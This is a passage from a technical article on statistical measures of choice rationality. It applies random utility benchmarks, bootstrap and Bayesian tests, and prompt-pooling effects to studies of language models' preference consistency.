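Carpentiere and colleagues use Falmagne's theorem to grade failures. For each option, they add up the sizes of its negative Block-Marschak polynomials. The list of these totals is the agent's negativity vector, which is all zeros exactly when the agent belongs to the benchmark.

They work through two examples with options x, y, z and w. In the first, the agent picks x from {x, y} in 50 percent of runs. It picks x in 60 percent when z is added, 70 percent when w is added instead, and 40 percent when both are added. The polynomial for x and {x, y} is 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.4. Another negative polynomial for x contributes 0.2, and the complete vector is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1).

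The second agent has the vector (0, 0.1, 0, 0). It satisfies regularity on every menu, but with four options regularity is no longer sufficient for random utility. The agent picks y from {y, z} in 40 percent of runs. Adding x lowers this to 30 percent, and adding w leaves it at 40. If the agent drew rankings at random, 10 percent of its draws would therefore put x above y and y above z, and none would put w above y and y above z. Adding both x and w could then lower y's share by at most 10 points, but it lowers it by 20.

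Carpentiere and colleagues compare two agents by matching each option of one with an option of the other. The first agent is less irrational than the second if some matching gives none of its options a larger entry than the option it is matched with, and no matching does the same for the second agent. This rule is only a partial order, because many pairs of agents cannot be ranked. For example, an agent with entries (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) cannot be ranked against one with (0.2, 0, 0), because its violations are smaller but affect more options.

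### Distance to the nearest mixture

Kitamura and Stoye measure how far the data are from the whole benchmark. Their statistic comes from *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), which deals with budgets, but the same formula works for menus. Each ranking r gets a weight w_r of at least zero, and the statistic is

J = N · min_w Σ_(A,a) (p̂(a, A) − Σ_r w_r)²,

where p̂ is the observed frequency, N is the number of observations, and the inner sum runs over the rankings that would pick a from A. As *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) states, J is zero if and only if the frequencies fit a random utility model. The factor N is there for statistical inference, since observed frequencies usually miss the benchmark by a little even when the agent belongs to it. Column generation makes the calculation easier by starting with a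 few rankings and adding others only when they would reduce the distance.

Carpentiere and colleagues doubt that standard distances can measure degrees of irrationality. In one example, two agents choose among x, y and z, and both pick x 60 percent of the time when offered all three. The first agent is evenly split on every pair. The second picks y 30 percent of the time and z 10 percent when offered all three. In pairs, it picks x over y and z over x 70 percent of the time, and is evenly split between y and z. The second agent has the worse negativity vector, (0.3, 0, 0.1) against (0.2, 0, 0), but both are equally far from uniform random choice when distance is the largest difference in any single probability.

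This objection has less force than it seems to, because uniform choice is only one member of the benchmark. If we look for the nearest member of all, the Euclidean distances are 0.10 for the first agent and 0.29 for the second. (These figures use all nine probabilities and require the weights on the rankings to add up to 1.)

### How many deciders could be irrational

Caliari and Petri ask what share of the deciders who produced the data could be irrational. We can treat each run of an AI model as a decider that would have chosen something from every menu, although the evaluator sees only one of these choices.

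Suppose half the diners in a restaurant choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are available, and the other half do the opposite. Both menus then show equal demand for chicken and steak, as they would if half the diners always preferred chicken and half always preferred steak. The data are therefore consistent with random utility, even though every diner violates axiom alpha. If the split is instead 51 to 49 in favour of chicken on both menus, at least 2 percent of diners must have chosen chicken both times, so not every diner can have switched.

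The general calculation similarly takes a ranking and adds up how often the answers depart from it on each menu tested. It leaves out the menu of only the ranking's two worst options, where an answer can't contradict any other. If the departures add up to 15 percent, at least 85 percent of deciders must follow the ranking on all the menus counted, even if every departure comes from a different decider. Caliari and Petri prove that the largest possible share of irrational deciders is exactly the smallest such total over all rankings, capped at 100 percent.

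The measure can therefore contradict the distance. Consider an agent that always prefers chicken and steak to frogs' legs. It picks chicken 97 percent of the time when offered only chicken and steak, but 99 percent of the time when frogs' legs are also on the menu. This violates regularity, because adding an option makes the agent more likely to pick chicken. Still, at least 96 percent of its runs must follow a ranking with chicken first.

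Long tests make the measure useless, because departures add up over menus. On the 8,807 menus in the watch experiment by Chang and colleagues, an agent that departs from its ranking in one answer per thousand has total departures of about 8.8, so all its deciders could be irrational. Caliari and Petri also prove that for every random utility model on five options, wholly irrational deciders could produce another whose probabilities are all within 0.04 of the first model's. This gap shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows.

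### A partial order instead of a distance

Ok and Tserenjigmid reject random utility as a standard of rationality for individuals. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time an issue comes up to decide whether to act as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. This behaviour fits a random utility model, but few people would call it rational. They argue that using the Kitamura-Stoye distance as an index assumes, without justification, that all behaviour that fits a random utility model is fully rational.

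*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* instead turns the frequencies into ordinary choices. For a cutoff λ between 0 and 1, it keeps every option that the agent picks at least λ times as often as the option it picks most from the same menu. The agent passes at that cutoff if some transitive preference, possibly one that leaves options unranked, explains the options kept. No single cutoff is right for all data. It makes sense to ignore the less popular option if the split is 99 to 1, but not if it is 51 to 49. The paper therefore uses all cutoffs, and calls one agent at least as rational as another if it passes at every cutoff where the other passes.

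For example, suppose an agent picks x over y in four fifths of runs, y over z in two thirds, and z over x in two thirds. From the full menu, it picks x and z equally often, each six times as often as y. At cutoffs above 1/2, the agent fails because only the majority choice in each pair is acceptable, and these choices form a cycle. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it passes because its choices fit a preference for x over y with no other ranking. Between 1/6 and 1/4, it fails because y is acceptable in every pair but not in the full menu. Below 1/6, it passes because every option is acceptable in every menu. The agent therefore passes on 5/12 of the range of cutoffs. Ok and Tserenjigmid use this fraction as an index for agents that the partial order cannot rank.

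The table compares the measures for three options.

| Agent | Negativity vector | Distance | Largest irrational share | Share of cutoffs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows (x, y, z) in 90% of runs, answers at random in 10% | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 17% | 0.98 |
| Answers uniformly at random | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Condorcet mixture | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Politician: (x, y, z) or (z, y, x), half each | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 100% | 0 |
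| 70% cycle in pairs, even split on the full menu | (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.08 | 100% | 0.43 |
| Even split in pairs, x from 60% of full menus | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 100% | 0.33 |
| x over y and z over x in 70%, full menu 60/30/10 | (0.3, 0, 0.1) | 0.29 | 100% | 0.17 |

The politician fails at every cutoff because it never picks the middle option y from the full menu, although it picks y from half of all pairs. Ok and Tserenjigmid want this result, but their method also gives the random chooser a perfect score. They defend that score by arguing that someone who is indifferent between all the options may sensibly toss a coin. An evaluator cannot tell from the frequencies whether a model is indifferent or is ignoring the question.

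A second drawback of the partial order for testing AI models is that it can't rank any two tremble models with different error rates. An evaluator who wants to rate a 2 percent slip rate as better than a 20 percent one has to use the index. Even the index starts to rise again once slips become frequent enough, as the agent approaches uniform choice. The method is practical for pairs, though. It took minutes on a personal computer with 27 options, 79 pairs and 144 human subjects.

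### The logit model inside a language model

Buchanan and Foster prove that when a language model answers with a single token, its choice follows a random utility model exactly. Before each token, the model computes a score u_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. It then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where τ is the temperature. An agent would choose with the same probabilities if it added independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, scaled by τ, to each score and picked the highest total. This is the logit model that Daniel McFadden introduced into economics, and it is a single-utility noise model.

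The result holds only within one prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, so the language model computes new scores for all the options. Any set of positive probabilities on a single menu fits a logit model, so the proof gives no reason to expect consistency across menus. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat consistency as something to test.

An evaluator can also make a model satisfy the benchmark by raising the temperature in the formula. Suppose a model scores chicken half a point above steak and frogs' legs when it sees all three, but half a point below steak when it sees only chicken and steak, and scores the options in every other pair equally. At temperature 1, it picks chicken 45 percent of the time from the full menu and 38 percent of the time when the only alternative is steak, which violates regularity. At temperature 1.5, it picks chicken 41 and 42 percent of the time, respectively,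 and its distance from the benchmark is zero, even though its scores are as inconsistent as before. Comparisons of models' distances should therefore use the same temperature, although a model with weaker preferences still has an advantage.

In a logit model with fixed scores, the odds between two options depend only on their own scores, so adding a third option leaves the odds unchanged. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Not all random utility models have it. Suppose half of all commuters prefer the train to any bus, and the others prefer any bus to the train but are evenly split between red and blue buses. If the only options are the train and a red bus, the odds between them are one to one. Adding a blue bus changes the odds between the train and the red bus to two to one, although every commuter has a fixed ranking. The Condorcet mixture also violates the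 property, since x is twice as likely as y in the pair but equally likely in the full menu.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. Companies have since released much stronger models. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it, and cycles were rare. But they calculated these results after showing each pair in both orders and averaging out the effect of position, a correction that a user who asks only once doesn't get.

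Position had a large effect when the two portfolios were identical. Nine of the twelve models put more than 95 percent of their probability, on average, on one of the two letters. Six of the seven open models favoured the first option. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does not leave the user worse off, because both letters lead to the same portfolio.

They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about fifteen. If a model never picks the inferior portfolio, any change in the odds also violates random utility, because regularity then requires both original shares to stay the same.

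The violation may still be tiny. If the share a model gives its favourite option falls from 99.9 to 98.5 percent, the odds change by a factor of fifteen, but the distance from the benchmark is small. Buchanan and Foster link the low scores to position bias, but strength of preference probably explains much of the pattern. They estimated how much each model's logits respond to a given difference in utility. Gemma 4 responded most and Llama 3.1 8B least. Among the seven open models, a stronger response goes with a lower score, except in Gemma 2. They also trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and these scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50.

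## Separating sampling noise from incoherence

The distances in the last section assume that the evaluator knows the model's choice probabilities. In practice she sees only how often the model picked each option in a limited number of runs, and these frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance. This sampling noise raises distance scores, so even a perfectly coherent model often scores above zero.

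### Why measured distances are too large

Suppose an agent picks x in half of all runs, both from {x, y} and from {x, y, z}. It satisfies regularity, but only just, since any increase in x's share of choices from the full menu would violate it. An evaluator who collects 20 answers per menu will see x chosen more often from the full menu than from the pair 44 percent of the time.

We can measure the violation as the amount by which x's frequency in the full menu exceeds its frequency in the pair, or zero if it doesn't. Chance errors that raise the difference increase this measure, but errors that lower the difference can't take the measure below zero, so the errors don't cancel out. With n answers per menu, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n), and the average violation is about 0.4 times that, or 0.063 for 20 answers and 0.006 for 2,000.

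| Picks x from {x, y} | Picks x from {x, y, z} | True violation | Average measured, 20 answers per menu | Average measured, 2,000 answers per menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.207 | 0.200 |

Asking every model the same number of questions doesn't solve the problem, because the bias depends on how decisive the model is. An agent that always picks x is also on the edge of the benchmark, but its answers never vary, so its score is always zero. A ranking by raw distance would put it ahead of the agent that picks x half the time, although both are coherent.

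Averaging many small experiments doesn't reduce the bias either. If the evaluator computes 100 scores from 20 answers per menu and averages them, she gets 0.063 again. She has to pool the 2,000 answers per menu and compute one score from them. The total bias also grows with the number of menus, because every condition that the agent barely satisfies adds its own chance violations. This bias probably contributed to PrefGraph's low pass rates for random utility.

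### Bootstrap tests

One way to separate sampling noise from incoherence is to compare the measured distance with the distances that a coherent agent would produce by chance. The evaluator starts from the null hypothesis that the model is coherent, and rejects it only if a coherent agent would rarely produce a distance at least this large.

Coherent agents differ in how much noise they produce, as the table shows. Simulating the nearest coherent agent tends to understate the noise when there are many conditions. Some conditions that the tested model barely satisfies will look comfortably satisfied in the sample by luck. The simulated agent will then rarely violate them, so too many coherent models would fail the test.

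Kitamura and Stoye avoid this in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* by shrinking the benchmark slightly. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the same procedure:

1. Compute the distance J from the observed frequencies to the nearest mixture of rankings.
2. Find the nearest mixture that gives each of the H possible rankings a weight of at least τ/H, where τ = √(log N / N) and N is the number of observations.
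3. Draw a new sample from the observed answers, with replacement, and calculate its frequencies.
4. Subtract the observed frequencies from the new ones, and add the differences to the choice probabilities from step 2.
5. Compute the distance from the result to the nearest mixture that respects the minimum weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and reject the null hypothesis if J exceeds 95 percent of the simulated distances.

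With three options and N = 2,000, the procedure requires every ranking to have a weight of at least 0.01. The gap between the probability of choosing x from {x, y} and from {x, y, z} equals the weight of the ranking (z, x, y), because that is the only ranking under which adding z changes the choice from x to z. The procedure therefore treats any agent with an estimated gap below 0.01 as if it were on the edge, where chance violations are most common.

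Kitamura and Stoye prove that, under fairly general conditions, the test controls the rate of false alarms in large samples, wherever in the benchmark the agent lies. When they applied it to British household spending, the estimated demand fell outside the benchmark, but not by a statistically significant amount. The main drawback is computing time, since the minimization has to run again for every resample, as *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* notes.

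When the sample is small, failing to reject coherence is weak evidence that an agent is coherent. The last agent in the table violates regularity by 0.2, but with 20 answers per menu, a test at the 5 percent level would miss this about two times in three. But with 100,000 answers per menu, even a violation of 0.01 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The test would almost certainly reject coherence, though few users would notice the difference. Evaluators should therefore report the distance and its margin of error along with the test result.

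### Bayesian comparison and the Llama experiment

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for coherence as well as against it. The evaluator calculates the probability of the data under the coherent benchmark and divides it by their probability under a model that allows any choice probabilities. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the benchmark's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. Half of all pairs of probabilities satisfy a single regularity condition, so the Bayes factor for that condition cannot exceed 2. A stricter benchmark can have a larger Bayes factor because its prior probability is lower.

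*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), is an early application to language models. It tested ten Llama models, five of them base models and five fine-tuned for chat or instructions. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, and each pair within a set appeared in six formats, in both orders and with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 choices, or 20 for each combination of model, pair and format.

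They compared the answers with two benchmarks, weak stochastic transitivity and random utility, neither of which implies the other. The Condorcet mixture satisfies only random utility. An agent that picks a over b and b over c in 90 percent of runs, but a over c in only 60 percent, satisfies only weak stochastic transitivity. For pairwise choices among up to five options, random utility requires only that the probabilities around any cycle of three sum to at most 2. This agent's probabilities of picking a over b, b over c and c over a are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, which sum to 2.2.

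Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316, the researchers' threshold for substantial evidence against a benchmark. Ten of these were against random utility and one was against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from fine-tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

For nine of the ten models, random utility was generally better supported than weak stochastic transitivity. Song and colleagues say this happened despite random utility's stricter constraints, but the strictness is probably part of the reason. With five options, only 5 percent of all possible choice probabilities satisfy random utility, so its Bayes factor can reach 20. Weak stochastic transitivity is satisfied by 12 percent, so its Bayes factor can reach only about 8.

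A model can also get a high Bayes factor without having any preferences. Suppose it always picks the first gamble in the prompt. When the two orders are combined, it has picked each gamble in exactly 10 of the 20 comparisons with each other gamble. These frequencies are well inside the random utility benchmark, and I calculate a Bayes factor of roughly 19 for it. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is 1, which is no evidence either way. The Llama results therefore show that clear violations were rare, but not that the models had stable preferences over the gambles.

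### Random behaviour as the null hypothesis

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by taking random choice as the null hypothesis. They accept that the agent approximately maximizes utility only if random choice would be unlikely to produce the data.

This test applies to budgets. It compares the agent with a random shopper, who picks the proportions in which to buy the goods without looking at prices or income. If the agent behaves like this, any of its observed proportions could equally well have occurred on any other day. The evaluator keeps the budgets fixed, shuffles the proportions among the days, rescales each bundle to use up that day's budget, and computes the CCEI again. The p-value is the share of all possible arrangements, including the original, whose CCEI is at least as high as the observed one.

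Take the agent from the section on prices, which bought (2, 4) at prices 1 and 2, and (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1. Its CCEI was 0.8. Exchanging the proportions gives (5, 2.5) on the first day and (2.5, 5) on the second. Neither bundle would have been affordable on the other day, so the CCEI rises to 1. The agent did worse than its own choices in the opposite order, and the p-value is 1. (Two purchases could never have produced a significant result. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2 with two purchases and 1/6 with three, so the evaluator needs at least four to get below 5 percent.)

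The test is valid for any number of purchases. Unlike Bronars's method, it doesn't require the evaluator to assume how random shoppers distribute their spending, because the shuffled data use the agent's own proportions. It gives the CCEI a cutoff with a statistical basis, which Varian's 0.95 lacked. It also works with other indices, including the money pump index and the swaps index.

However, a rational agent can fail the test. If an agent always buys equal quantities of two goods, shuffling changes nothing, so the p-value is 1 even though the CCEI is 1. Shuffling is also awkward for listed options because the pick from one menu may not be available in another. The evaluator can instead simulate random picks from each menu.

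For AI models, the reversed test is a useful complement to a test of random utility, because a model that chooses at random satisfies random utility perfectly. An evaluator who can reject neither randomness nor coherence probably needs more data.

### Estimating an error rate

Dembo (2019) argues in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* that minimizing a distance to rational data has no statistical foundation unless we specify how the errors arise. In her model, the agent makes its true, rational choice with probability 1 − π and a random mistake with probability π. A good index should then reflect π.

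She first proves in general what the long tests with menus already suggested: with any positive error rate, the chance of passing an exact test falls to zero as the data grow. (Her proof divides the purchases into separate pairs, each of which has some chance of containing a contradiction.)

Three common indices don't solve this problem:

- The CCEI can only fall or stay the same as purchases are added. In the limit it depends on which mistakes are possible, but not on how often they occur. An agent that errs 1 percent of the time ends up with the same CCEI as one that errs 30 percent of the time, or as a random chooser with the same range of choices.
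- Varian's index depends on the agent's true preferences as well as its error rate. An agent that wants equal amounts of two goods and one that wants only the cheaper good can make mistakes equally often and get different expected scores.
- The Houtman-Maks index underestimates the number of errors because some mistakes don't contradict any other choice.

The result for the CCEI matters especially for AI models, because evaluators can ask them thousands of questions. With enough questions, the CCEI can no longer distinguish a nearly perfect model from a random one, even though more data normally makes a score more reliable. As evidence that this sensitivity matters in practice, Echenique cites a 2018 study by Opatrny in which low CCEI values often came from a single observation.

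Dembo's alternative represents each purchase as a dot and links two dots if the purchases contradict each other. Two error-free purchases are never linked, so every link involves at least one mistake. Because mistakes are random, the links form a random graph. Her algorithm removes the dot with the most links, recounts, and repeats until no links remain, then classifies the removed purchases as errors.

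In one simulation with 200 budgets, the agent made 54 mistakes. The algorithm flagged 39 purchases, of which 36 were real mistakes, and missed the other 18. Over 100 simulations with an error rate of 30 percent, it flagged 20.7 percent of purchases on average. With 800 budgets, the average rose to 25.4 percent. The share of flagged purchases therefore has the same weakness as the Houtman-Maks index, which it approximates.

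If the evaluator knows what the mistakes look like, she can correct for the missing ones by simulating how many links a typical mistake has. With 200 budgets, this raised the average estimate to 26.6 percent, but larger samples didn't reliably remove the remaining bias. Dembo applied the method to 47 people who each divided 50 budgets between two risky assets. Assuming mistakes were spread evenly over each budget, she found that the middle half of the subjects had error rates between about 5 and 14 percent.

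The method works less well when AI models compare listed options in pairs. Two different pairs share at most one option, so no two answers contradict each other directly. If a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, its answers would have no links and its estimated error rate would be zero. Dembo suggests extending the method to longer cycles, which would be necessary for pairwise comparisons.

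### Simulating a coherent agent with noise

Another approach is to fit a coherent agent to the data, add noise to its choices, and check whether the simulated data look like the real data. Boccardi (2015), in *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models*, does this for purchases made under budgets. She finds the rational purchases nearest to the observed ones, treats the differences as errors, and predicts what the agent would choose from new budgets. She judges the theory of utility maximization by how precise these predictions are. They are less precise when the errors are large or when the budgets place few restrictions on rational behaviour.

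The noise is easier to simulate for repeated answers from an AI model because, if the runs are independent, the choice probabilities and the number of runs determine how much the frequencies should vary. Chawla and colleagues use this fact in their experiment with seven open models. They asked the models which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. Every pair appeared in both orders under four prompts, which used two wordings, each with and without a role such as a professional comedian.

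Their measure is based on the condition that GPT-OSS 20B violated in the driverless-car task, known as strong stochastic transitivity. They first order the items by Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against all the others. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they measure how far the probability of picking i over k falls short of the larger of the other two, and take the average:

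D = (1/|T|) Σ_((i,j,k) in T) max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

where p_ij is the probability of picking i over j and T is the set of ordered triples. If p_ij and p_jk are both 0.7 and p_ik is 0.5, the triple contributes 0.2.

Sampling noise biases D upward because D averages violations that can't be negative. To find out how much of D is noise, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and equals one half when the counts are equal. They simulate 1,000 datasets from it, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data, and calculate D for each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a D at least as large as the observed one.

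They repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt wording and option order, fitting a new curve each time. The observed D was significantly above the simulated average in every reported case. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. So prompt wording and option order can't fully explain the violations.

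The control for labels is weaker. Chawla and colleagues labelled the options with random letters but did not repeat the test with fixed labels. Their algorithm, as written, draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all prompts and both orders. A model biased towards a particular letter would therefore consistently favour an item in one pair because of its label, and might favour that item's rival in another pair. This could create violations that controlling for prompt and order wouldn't remove.

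### What rejecting a single utility function leaves open

Chawla and colleagues' test rejects only the single-utility noise model, not random utility in general. Suppose an agent follows the ranking (i, j, k) in 40 percent of runs, (j, k, i) in 30 percent and (k, i, j) in 30 percent. It picks i over j and j over k in 70 percent of runs, but i over k in only 40 percent. The deficit of 0.3 is more than three times the largest median excess in the experiment, yet the agent's distance from the random utility benchmark is zero.

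Their own explanation for the violations is also a random utility model. In each run, the language model first draws one of up to five sets of scores. With some probability α it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model for the scores it drew. If it has drawn set k, it picks i over j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)),

where θ_ik is the score of item i in set k. Coin flips and Bradley-Terry choices both satisfy random utility, and the benchmark is convex, so any mixture of them satisfies it too.

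The effective number of orderings that a model uses is exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the probability of drawing set k. It is 1 if the model always draws the same set and 2 if it draws two sets equally often. The table gives this number, with the median excess deficit in parentheses.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (0.078) | 4.1 (0.021) | 1.6 (0.024) | 3.0 (0.017) |
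| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (0.026) | 2.0 (0.019) | 2.0 (0.012) | 2.2 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (0.086) | 1.0 (0.041) | 1.0 (0.028) | 1.0 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (0.033) | 1.0 (0.031) | 3.1 (0.011) | 1.0 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (0.092) | 1.0 (0.077) | 3.5 (0.058) | 4.9 (0.063) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 (0.039) | 4.5 (0.055) | 1.9 (0.038) | 3.0 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (0.086) | 3.0 (not reported) | 1.0 (0.017) | 1.1 (0.0002) |

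These counts are less certain than they look. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly, and in tests on simulated data the method became less accurate with five orderings, the most it allows. The method also can't distinguish several orderings from a single ordering with correlated errors.

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the most common ordering, with a weight of 59 percent, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 percent, favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 has a single ordering, which resembles the most common human one.

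On factual questions, having more than one ordering is a sign of confusion. DeepSeek-R1 places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, which have a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st in its main ordering. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Random utility allows this variation, so the variation would not add to the model's distance from that benchmark.

But the mixture doesn't explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, even though the test had rejected a single ordering with independent noise. The clearest example is OLMo 3 on half-lives, with an excess deficit of 0.077, which a single ordering with independent noise can't produce. The cause could be a preference for certain letters, or the model may judge some pairs in ways that no mixture of rankings can reproduce. Chawla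 and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by drawing new letters for every run and then testing the data against random utility itself.

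## Answers that change with the prompt

A language model can rank the same options differently when an evaluator rewords the question or lists the options in another order. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares prompts whose instructions look essentially identical. Switching between them changes which items a model picks and the strength of biases such as a preference for one position in the list. Sometimes a careful reading of the prompt explains the change, but more often the researchers could see no reason for it.

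Suppose a model ranks three options x, y, z under one wording and z, y, x under another. We can describe it as one agent that contradicts itself, or as two agents that are each perfectly rational. Evaluators often choose between these descriptions without noticing, because they average the answers over all prompts before computing a score. Averaging makes a model look more rational by some scores and less rational by others.

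### What averaging does to a score

Suppose every prompt offers the same menus, and prompt k supplies the same share w_k of the answers to each menu. If p_k denotes the model's choice probabilities under prompt k, the pooled choice probabilities are p̄ = Σ w_k p_k.

Take the distance d to the random utility benchmark first, and let q_k be the member of the benchmark nearest to p_k. The benchmark is convex, so the average of these members, Σ w_k q_k, also belongs to it. The pooled data can be no further from the benchmark than from this one member, which gives

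d(p̄) ≤ ‖Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)‖ ≤ Σ w_k ‖p_k − q_k‖ = Σ w_k d(p_k).

The pooled distance therefore never exceeds the average distance within prompts. It can be much smaller, because deviations in opposite directions cancel.

The swaps index behaves the other way. For a fixed ranking P, let L_P(p) be the average number of better-ranked options that the model passes over. Since this is an average over answers, its value for the pooled data is the weighted average of its values for the prompts. The index I is the lowest L_P over all rankings. If P* is the best ranking for the pooled data, then

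I(p̄) = Σ w_k L_P*(p_k) ≥ Σ w_k I(p_k),

because each prompt's own best ranking does at least as well on that prompt as P* does. The pooled index therefore never falls below the average within prompts. The same argument covers the Houtman-Maks index, expressed as a share of answers.

The result for random utility depends on using the same menus under every prompt. Suppose one prompt offers only {x, y} and the model picks y, while another offers only {x, y, z} and the model picks x. The choices under each prompt are consistent with random utility, but the combined data violates it because adding z raises x's share from 0 to 100 percent.

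Chang and colleagues pooled their data by shuffling the watches before every question. Each shuffle is equivalent to drawing one order for all 18 watches and listing those on the menu in that order, so the choice frequencies are averages over all possible orders. Both models they tested, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, departed significantly from random utility. Shuffling can't explain this, because averaging never increases the distance from random utility.

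But shuffling could have affected the comparison between the two models, in which DeepSeek was closer to the benchmark. A model that always picks the first watch would appear to choose uniformly at random, so its distance would be zero. If a model picks the first watch in half of its runs, its distance is at most half of what the other runs would give on their own. DeepSeek may therefore be closer because its preferences are more consistent than GPT-6 Luna's, or just because it is more sensitive to position.

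### Three agents that look the same when pooled

Consider three agents that an evaluator asks about the pairs from x, y and z, using two prompts equally often.

The reversing agent always follows the ranking x, y, z under one prompt and z, y, x under the other. Within each prompt, its random utility distance and swaps index are both zero. In the pooled data, it picks each option from each pair half the time. Its random utility distance is still zero, because the pooled choices are a mixture of two rankings, but its swaps index rises to 0.5 per pair.

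Under one prompt, the cycling agent picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each in 90 percent of runs. Under the other prompt, it makes the opposite choices, also in 90 percent of runs. The three probabilities in the first cycle add up to 2.7, but random utility allows at most 2. In the nearest member of the benchmark, each is two thirds, so the Euclidean distance is 0.57, counting both probabilities in each pair. The opposite cycle is equally far away. Pooling the two gives 50 percent for every pair and a distance of zero.

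The third agent flips a coin for every answer.

| Agent | Random utility distance within prompts | Pooled | Swaps per pair within prompts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cycling | 0.57 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled answers are identical for these agents, so any score computed from them is identical too. A swaps index of 0.5 is the worst possible when each choice is between two options. Any answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with the reverse ranking, so one of the two always matches at least half the answers.

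Adding the full menu makes it slightly easier to tell the reversing agent from the coin-flipper. The reversing agent picks x from that menu half the time and z half the time, but never y. If all four menus are equally common, its pooled swaps index is 0.50 per menu, against 0.625 for the coin-flipper. However, the rankings nearest to its pooled answers are x > z > y and z > x > y, which both put y last, although the agent ranks y in the middle under both prompts.

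### Reporting the gap separately

Evaluators could avoid this confusion by reporting both the average score within prompts and the gap between that average and the pooled score. For the swaps index, the reversing agent would have an average of 0 and a gap of 0.50, the cycling agent 0.37 and 0.13, and the coin-flipper 0.50 and 0. The gap is zero exactly when a single ranking is among the best for every prompt.

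The random utility gap is less useful, because it is also zero for an agent that reverses its entire ranking. But the average random utility distance within prompts is worth adding, because it shows that the cycling agent's 0.37 doesn't come from a single ranking with random slips.

Both parts of the report depend on the mix of prompts. If the reversing agent receives one prompt nine times as often as the other, its gap falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Evaluators should therefore weight prompts by how often users are likely to send them, or state that they weighted all prompts equally.

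Sampling noise can also create a gap. The swaps index is based on the ranking that best fits the observed answers, including their chance errors, so it is too low on average in small samples. Splitting the answers by prompt makes each sample smaller and the bias larger. For example, suppose a system flips a fair coin to choose between the same two options, ten times under each of two prompts. Its expected index is about 0.38 within each prompt and 0.41 for the pooled answers, although the prompts have no effect.

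To correct for this, the evaluator can shuffle the prompt labels among the answers to each menu. Recomputing the gap after each of many shuffles shows how large it would be if the prompts made no difference.

### Moral rankings that reverse with the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling noise by reading the models' probabilities directly. They showed five models two short descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was morally worse. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each number as the first token of its reply. All five models ran without reasoning.

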